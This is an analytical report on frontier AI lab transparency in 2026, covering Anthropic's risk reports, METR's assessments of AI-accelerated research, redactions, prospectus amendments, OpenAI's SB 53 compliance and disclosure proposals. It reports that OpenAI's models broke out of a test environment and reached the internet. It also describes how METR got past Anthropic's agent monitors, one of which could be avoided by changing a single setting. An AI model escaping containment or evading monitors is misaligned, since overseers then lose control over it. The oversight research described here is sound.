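Outsiders learned far more from Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. The company published its second general risk report, which runs to 186 pages, on August 14, 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary by a reader interested in cybersecurity, Anthropic raised its rating of the danger from misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also admitted that it had overlooked an eleven-month gap in the software that screens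 for help with chemical and biological weapons.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he had been wrong to doubt the value of such reports, because Anthropic had revealed alarming facts it could have kept to itself. He added that this assumed the company had not left out the worst of them.

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, read a private version of the report and could check part of that assumption. It wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If each model helps to build the next one faster, governments and safety researchers have less time to react to each one.

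Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the company's central estimate was a speed-up of just under 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called a true figure above 2x "plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97x.

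The public statement was technically accurate, since 1.97 is less than two. But Anthropic's safety policy attached importance to a factor of two, and readers of the public report could not have known how close the company was to it. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models in use in July were low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

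METR published its own assessment of the speed-up on the same day. Between August 12 and October 29, Anthropic had given it internal measurements from training runs, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as three would not have surprised them. They estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October 2026. This estimate was subjective, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it.

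Including the unreleased models changed what outsiders could infer. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at public releases could argue for one sudden jump and no lasting change of pace. Adding the internal models made that argument much harder to defend and raised the test-score estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. He notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known forecaster of AI progress, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. So even well-informed outsiders learned something they had not worked out from system cards.

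### The missing evidence

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could report where a redaction mattered and shared its main conclusions freely, but readers had to trust its judgment more than METR would have liked.

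Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he defended them by saying that the details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up their own work. This is a stronger case for secrecy than most companies can make, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the danger that METR was measuring. But Anthropic is also about to sell shares, which gives it a reason to withhold embarrassing details, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of the redacted material was withheld for that reason.

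METR's independence therefore matters a great deal. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although labs give it access to models and credits for using them. It also works inside a lab only if the lab invites it, which gives it a reason to avoid offense. But METR told readers that Anthropic's August report had understated the speed-up, which is decent evidence that it did not hold back.

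During the autumn, Anthropic had loosened its control over what METR published. In September, METR (2026) summarized its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 in a text that Anthropic could review and edit. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, was based only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact only non-public information.

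Anthropic redacted nothing in October and most of the best evidence in November, although its formal powers to redact had shrunk. The most likely reason is that METR had seen much more by then. The amount of redaction is therefore a poor measure of a lab's openness, because a lab that shows an evaluator nothing sensitive has nothing to redact. A lab that allows no outside evaluation also avoids having an evaluator report that its last report understated a risk.

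Mowshowitz suggests that Congress demand the full version and endorses a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could act on the redacted evidence in ways that METR cannot, for instance by imposing conditions on the use of AI in AI research.

### Eight days in November

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It had filed a prospectus (an S-1) with the US securities regulator and amended it twice around the time of METR's publication.

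| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 12 to October 29 | METR examines Anthropic's internal data |
| August 14 | Anthropic's public risk report puts the speed-up below two |
| November 2 | The first amendment states that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its threshold |
| November 5 | METR publishes its two reports |
| November 9 | Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives its uncertain view that this model has not met the threshold |
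| November 10 | The second amendment states that Anthropic has met it |

Cotra (2026) explains the threshold in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic crosses it if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. Cotra concluded on November 6 that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

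The publication of METR's reports can't explain Anthropic's first amendment, which came three days earlier. METR's work could still have contributed. Anthropic must have read the assessment before publication to redact it, so it probably knew the main conclusion when it wrote the amendment.

The share sale is another possible explanation. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face expensive lawsuits, so Anthropic's lawyers had good reason to correct any impression that the threshold was still far away. A third possible explanation is that Anthropic could see from its own data, without METR's help, how well its unreleased models were doing. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

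The second amendment looks more like a response to METR, since the research can hardly have changed much in eight days. But Anthropic may simply have finished evaluating its data, which it was still doing at the time of the first amendment, according to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (Yang, 2026). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation to investors, which cited what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than" what it had observed from current ones. The amendment therefore does not contradict the system card, which concerns a single model.

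Outside scrutiny, securities law and new internal evidence are therefore all consistent with the timing. Drafts of the amendments might show which mattered most. It is reasonable to think METR led Anthropic to make the change sooner or more plainly, but the order of events doesn't prove that Anthropic would otherwise have stayed silent.

In any case, only a statement changed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called on September 12 for the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the original prospectus to mean that the company was willing to host outside evaluators but not to slow down alone. In the first amendment, Anthropic wrote that it had no plans to let Claude design and build future frontier models without substantial human oversight, and that it was considering a change to its policy to preserve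 human control. A binding rule of that kind would be a change in conduct, but Anthropic said only that it was considering one.

### Corrections that followed a private reading

Criticism is more clearly linked to change in METR's earlier reviews, though the changes were to documents. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work. Anthropic sent METR a revised version on March 3, and METR expected the company to make the same changes to the public report.

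Something similar happened with Anthropic's February risk report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR objected that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from the kind of survey Anthropic had used. It also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR published two versions of the review, one of the report as it stood and one that allowed for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make.

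By July, Anthropic's policy contained the threshold for a doubling in pace, which covers the possibility that METR said the February report had missed. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among several changes to the policy since the previous report. METR's objection may well have contributed to this change, although Anthropic's own researchers could have noticed the same weakness as their models improved.

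METR's doubts about surveys also proved useful in November. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run. If Anthropic had published only the poll, readers might have assumed a much larger acceleration than the doubling METR found.

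In each of these cases, the reader who brought about or encouraged a correction had seen more than the public. Publication still gave METR some leverage, because Anthropic knew that an unanswered objection could appear in print. Public reports that no outsider had checked would have lacked both the additional detail and the prospect of a published objection.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

Chen (2026) reported on August 22, in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, that OpenAI wanted the state to expand the safeguards in SB 53. About three weeks later, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused the company of having broken SB 53 at least three times that year.

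The accusation described in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) rests largely on OpenAI's own publications. In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Each model would get a risk tier from one to three for each danger, and each tier would require particular safeguards. But the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September contained no tiers.

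OpenAI answered that it was confident it complied. It had tested the models under its older, voluntary Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. OpenAI said the new framework explains how those practices fit regulators' requirements. It did not rate Astra leniently, giving it the highest rating for cyber risk, "critical". But the Midas Project points out that the older framework does not assess loss of control, so OpenAI's answer does not cover that danger.

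An outsider can't tell from a system card whether OpenAI assigned the tiers and left them out, or never assigned them. SB 53 makes following a framework and publishing a summary of risk assessments separate duties, so a lab that assigned the tiers but kept them private might have broken only the duty to publish, while a lab that never assigned them might have broken both. California's attorney general could find out by suing and demanding the records, but the breaches remain allegations until an official or a court examines them.

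This progress came mostly from the law. OpenAI wrote the new framework because of SB 53, and the threat of a penalty made its promises more than a statement of intent. Disclosure then let a small organization compare those promises with the system cards without access to OpenAI. Other intermediaries make such comparisons easier. For example, Free Systems' *Model Cards* condenses 28 system cards from nine labs into short profiles that show gaps in their reporting.

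None of this shows that OpenAI's testing became safer. If OpenAI's reply is right, its engineers continued to use the older framework, and the legally required one mainly described their work to regulators. Such a document can look like oversight even though the lab makes its real decisions under a different one. SB 53 prevents this only if someone enforces the promises in the document a lab files.

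Enforcement could also discourage labs from making specific promises. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that labs are free to choose their own rules as long as they follow them. OpenAI got into trouble partly because it had promised something specific enough for an outsider to check. If the attorney general penalized it, other labs might keep their promises more carefully, or they might promise less. A lab that promises only to "consider appropriate safeguards" would be almost impossible to catch breaking that promise.

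### After the break-out

OpenAI had more reason than most to report on loss of control, because its models had broken out of a contained test environment and exploited security weaknesses to reach the internet. It disclosed this in July, though SB 53 probably did not require it to do so publicly. The company may have wanted to warn others, or expected the news to come out anyway because its models had reached other people's systems.

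Disclosure helped outsiders study this kind of failure. METR has published a brief independent investigation of how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. It has also tried to defeat the internal systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their own agents. Work like this can show whether a lab would notice the next break-out, unlike a company's announcement that it takes the matter seriously.

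It is much harder to show that the disclosure changed how labs run their tests. A lab that had learned from the break-out might cut test environments off from the internet, watch its agents more closely, or stop some tests. To detect such changes, an outsider would need to compare the lab's arrangements before and after July, which a public account of one incident does not allow. A lack of further announcements would not help either, because labs could be running safer tests or just disclosing less.

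The system cards allow one small before-and-after comparison. In May, OpenAI promised to rate each new model for loss of control, but the June card for the GPT-5.6 preview contained no such rating. The September card for Astra had none either, although OpenAI had just announced the break-out, which made that danger vivid. OpenAI may have tightened its tests without mentioning it in the card, its main public safety document for a new model.

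## What frontier labs should tell each audience

A public system card can contain only what is safe for everyone to read, including rivals and criminals, so an official who relies on it learns no more than a customer does. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US federal agency NTIA, recommended describing each AI system at several levels of detail for different readers and keeping some of the material confidential. More recent proposals set out what some of those descriptions should contain.

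### Governments and models inside the lab

Labs often use a new model in their own research for weeks or months before releasing it. A system card published at release comes too late for anyone to act on the risks of that period. California's SB 53 requires large labs to send the state summaries of these risks but doesn't specify which facts to include. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes 15 questions for labs to answer. The last column of the table is an inference about how an official could use the answers.

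| Subject | What the lab would disclose | What an official could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models are related to public ones, where their abilities differ, their scores on a few tests of AI research skill, and their share of the computation the lab spends on running models internally | Notice a jump in ability before release |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how | Judge how far an error could spread before anyone noticed |
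| Safeguards | What protections exist, how the lab has tried to defeat them, and how the models score on tests for misaligned behavior and for how easily people can monitor them | Ask for better monitoring or a further test |
| Governance | Banned uses, rules for staff, who has access, which worrying behaviors the lab watches for and how it would respond, and how it updates its practices | Check after an incident whether the lab followed its own plan |

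The questions cover any model that does sensitive work inside the lab, such as generating training data, even if the public can use it too. Otherwise a lab could escape the duty by releasing a model while still using it to help build the next one.

Charnock and colleagues would start with four items: the worrying behaviors and planned responses, the difference in abilities, the safeguards, and the share of training changes that an expert reviews. The last is probably the most useful because officials could track it from one report to the next. If it fell from 90% to 40% in six months, they would know to ask what had replaced the reviewers. They would also need to know how the lab measured it, since a lab could count a ten-second glance as a review.

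The lab would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of internal models changed significantly. The researchers prefer a separate report to a section in a system card, because a lab that released nothing for six months would have no system card to report in.

Governments should also receive the full risk assessment behind each summary. METR could see how close Anthropic's estimated research speed-up was to a factor of two only because it had read the private version. Labs' voluntary promises are a poor substitute. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked one lab down for vague wording, such as a statement that it would "aim to" share relevant information with governments.

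Officials need an account from someone other than the lab who has seen inside it. Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders can't easily verify a lab's own reports, but they think labs have little incentive to mislead because a false statement stays on record. That is too optimistic, since Cruise's report to American regulators was also on record and still left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

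### Evaluators inside the lab

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work in a lab's offices with about the same access to systems, staff and documents as the lab's own risk assessors. The lab would have to give a reason for refusing a request. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The lab could redact sensitive information, but not findings that were only embarrassing, and the evaluators would state whether any redaction affected their conclusions. The lab would publish which recommendations it accepted and why it declined the others. If a serious problem remained, the evaluators could take it to the lab's board and eventually to a government.

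There is already some evidence that this kind of access changes what labs do. In March 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. One system watched only activity labeled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so an agent could avoid it by changing one setting. METR also found a bug that left some agents' work unmonitored. Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours, and few public reports are so clearly linked to a change in a lab's conduct.

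The second trial was more limited. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigated the breakout of OpenAI's models. They had planned two days at OpenAI and spent six after the company agreed to extra visits. But they couldn't question the model involved or directly examine data from the affected systems, and OpenAI could redact almost any nonpublic information. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught this failure, because it arose much earlier in development.

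Anthropic has also tried marking redactions, with a footnote giving the reason for each. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed five such redactions on their scope, the reason given, the balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. METR found all five broadly reasonable, but thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage. One of the four passages marked as intellectual property contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. Labels show readers what kind of information is missing, but only someone who has seen the passage can tell whether its label is accurate.

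Longer arrangements have begun since then. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers will at least know what it could not examine. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the agreements but points out that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged.

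Access is of little use if the evaluator has a reason to be lenient. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum signed by more than 100 people, calls for evaluators to control what they write. Labs should not own evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings.

### Customers, operators and affected people

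A car lender that builds a loan assistant on a frontier model needs to know where the model fails at that kind of work. The law firm Hill Dickinson, in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, advises businesses to demand information about a model's abilities, limits and safeguards, and to test the model in the settings where they will use it instead of relying on the supplier's assurances.

A lab can help by naming known failures and the conditions that cause them. The lender can't act on a warning that the model "may make mistakes." If the lab disclosed that the model misread 8% of figures in photographed documents but under 1% in scans, the lender could ask applicants for scans and show the loan officer a warning beside any figure taken from a photograph. The lab should tell customers when an update changes one of these failures, because they may have designed their checks around the old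 version.

Suppose the assistant misreads the applicant's pay slip and the lender refuses her. The lender can correct her file but can't repair the model, and other lenders' applicants may have the same problem. She needs a way to report the error to the lab through the lender. The lender would send the lab the model version and a description of the error, without her name. The lab would have a fixed time to say whether it knew of the fault and what it would do about it, and it would warn other customers if the fault was serious. The lender would pass the answer on to her and recheck similar applications. It should correct her case immediately, without waiting for the lab.

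Software security is a partial precedent. Companies have ways to receive reports of flaws, and some pay the people who find them. Princeton CITP, a technology policy center, helped organize a 2024 workshop on outside testing of AI and noted that general-purpose AI did not yet have similar arrangements.

### A short label for the public

Perault's *AI Model Facts* proposes a brief fact sheet for each new model. It could give the model's release date, training data cutoff, supported languages, and scores on well-established tests, along with the company's headquarters location and links to the terms of service. The developer would have to correct the sheet if it knew an important fact had changed. The proposal's publisher, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI startups that would save money if the law required no more than this.

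The label would help someone choose a model for everyday use. For example, a user who knew that the training data ended in April would not trust the model's account of a June election. But a reader could not tell from it whether the model was dangerous, or whether anyone outside the company had tested it. A better label would add whether the model had reached one of the lab's danger thresholds, who had checked that, any serious incidents, and what had changed since the previous version.

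The questions should stay the same from one model to the next so that readers can notice when an answer disappears. According to NTIA, Meta's documentation for its first LLaMA model broke down the training data by source, including 67% from one collection of web pages. For LLaMA 2, Meta mentioned only a "new mix" of public data. If Meta had filled out the same form for both models, readers could have compared the two answers and asked why the breakdown was gone.

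Each label also needs a version number and a permanent identifier for the model, which the American government inventories lacked. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is feasible for test results. Its system matches different names for the same model, links each score to the exact test that produced it, and presents the same record differently to researchers and policy readers.

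### One test result in four documents

Suppose a lab tests a model on 100 unpublished questions about laboratory problems that someone making a biological weapon might face. The model answers 83 correctly with its safety filters off. The lab's safety framework requires stronger security for any model that scores 85% or more. The model gives useful answers to six with the filters on, which is how customers use it.

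*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's industry department (ISED), uses a score of 83 out of 100 to explain why evaluators should report a range. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, which is roughly where the model would likely score on a large number of similar questions. The range includes the 85% threshold, so the lab can't be confident that its model is below it.

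An outside evaluator then writes 100 similar questions, and the model answers 88 correctly with the filters off. Chance could easily explain the difference between the two scores. If the two sets are equally hard, the scores can be combined into 171 out of 200, or 85.5%, which is just above the threshold.

| Document | What it should contain about this result |
|---|---|
| Government file | Both scores and their ranges, the model version and settings, every run of the test, secure access to the questions, the lab's decision and who made it, and when staff began using the model |
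| Evaluator's report | Both scores, how the evaluator wrote its questions, what access it had, any disagreement with the lab, and a marked gap where the lab removed sample questions for public safety |
| Customer's instructions | The filters let through six answers in 100, this result may not hold if the customer retrains the model, and legitimate biology questions may also meet a refusal |
| Public summary | The lab scored the model at 83% (range 74% to 89%) and an outside evaluator at 88%, the threshold is 85%, and the lab is applying stronger security because the model may have crossed it |

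All four documents would carry the same result number, model version and test date. If the public summary said only that the model "scored below 85%", anyone could compare it with the evaluator's report and find the higher score. A customer using version 4.1 could see that the lab had tested version 4.0, and ask whether the result still applied. Officials could read the questions removed at the marked gap and decide whether public safety was the real reason. They could also see whether the lab had run the test five times and published only the lowest score.

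The lab could also publish the government file's digital fingerprint, a short code that software calculates from the file's contents. If someone later altered the file, the code would no longer match, though a match would not prove that the original was true.

Consistency alone is weak evidence, because a lab could copy the same false score into all three documents. The evaluator's separate test is the strongest check, but such checks are rare. Reuel and colleagues examined more than 100,000 published results and found that 98.2% of model-test pairs had scores from only one party. When several organizations had reported comparable results, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of cases.

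### Misuse, trade secrets and rivals

Publishing the questions in this example could help the people the lab is trying to stop. ISED recommends withholding dangerous test material and methods that defeat safeguards, but explaining how the evaluator built and checked the test. Withholding the questions also keeps them out of later models' training data. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, summarized a discussion in which participants called what to share an open question.

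But a lab can explain a dangerous test without publishing instructions for causing harm. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) draws on consultation with 23 experts to set a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, and includes a three-page template. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) later compared three published model reports with the standard. Preventing misuse is a good reason to withhold particular details, but labs should still publish the score and its uncertainty.

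Trade secrets are a more serious problem with evaluators than with the public, because evaluators working inside a lab may see secrets unrelated to their work. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest company-managed computers, limits on taking copies away, and a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor. Labs may also worry that a court could demand documents they shared with evaluators. An agreement can require evaluators to notify the lab of such a demand where the law allows, but it can't guarantee the documents will stay secret.

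Disclosure can also speed up competition even when it reveals no method. If a lab announced that it was devoting far more computation to internal AI research, rivals might feel they had to do the same. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues would give such figures to regulators in confidence or publish only broad summaries. This restriction makes sense for computation and training methods, but much less sense for a failed safeguard that the lab has already repaired, since other labs could use the information to avoid the same fault.

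### Costs and compelled speech

Perault argues that disclosure laws burden startups most. A large company has lawyers who can check every statement, while a startup might have to divert engineers from its product and follow different rules in each state. This is a good argument against making every small developer file a full risk assessment, but a weak one against the proposals for frontier labs, since SB 53 already exempts smaller developers from most of its duties. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues did not estimate the cost of their proposal, though they expect most of it to come from setting up the first report.

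Perault also raises a constitutional objection. American courts generally accept compulsory commercial disclosures if they are "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not too burdensome. He cites a federal appeals court that blocked a California law requiring moderation reports from social media companies because it made the companies express views on disputed subjects. In another case, the same court held that constitutional limits can apply even when only the government sees a disclosure.

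This is a reason to write the questions carefully. A law that required test results, review rates and incident counts would probably be easier to defend than one that required predictions, because a test result is a fact, while a lab's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe is closer to an opinion.

### Fixed measures and low ceilings

If labs must report the same scores every quarter, they can train models to do well on those tests. The tests can also become too easy. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues suggest two tests of AI research and programming skill but acknowledge that the best models may soon score too high for the results to distinguish them. A regulator could keep asking the same question while allowing the test to change. When a lab replaced a test, it would run both the old and new tests once on the same model so that readers could connect the two series of scores.

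A lab might also avoid looking for problems it would have to disclose. Evaluators who choose their own tests can reduce that risk, especially if the lab doesn't know in advance which tests they will use.

Labs may still treat any list as the most they need to disclose. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues say their list is incomplete and that others should improve it, but a lab's lawyers could easily ignore that. The rule that evaluators can request anything relevant, and that the lab must justify a refusal, is a stronger protection. Perault would leave everything beyond his label voluntary and expects companies to compete on openness. Several companies' scores on the transparency index fell sharply in 2025, which gives some reason to doubt that they will.

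### What labs and governments have tried

| Proposal | Experience so far |
|---|---|
| Confidential reports on internal models | California requires summaries, but nobody has tested the 15 questions as a standard set |
| Embedded evaluators | Two short trials, with longer arrangements since October 2026 |
| Redactions marked with reasons | Anthropic marked five, and METR checked them |
| A common reporting form | Twenty organizations have answered a voluntary international questionnaire, according to OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* |
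| Linked records of test results | Reuel and colleagues' system covers 5,816 models |
| A short public label | The software company Twilio has a voluntary version, but no government is known to require Perault's |
| A route from affected people to the lab | No known trial of the full route |
| Four matching accounts of one result | No known trial |

A small trial could test the last proposal. One lab, one evaluator and one customer could prepare the documents for a single result, then ask an official and a journalist who had not seen the test to look for contradictions. The organizers could plant a few errors and count how many the readers found.
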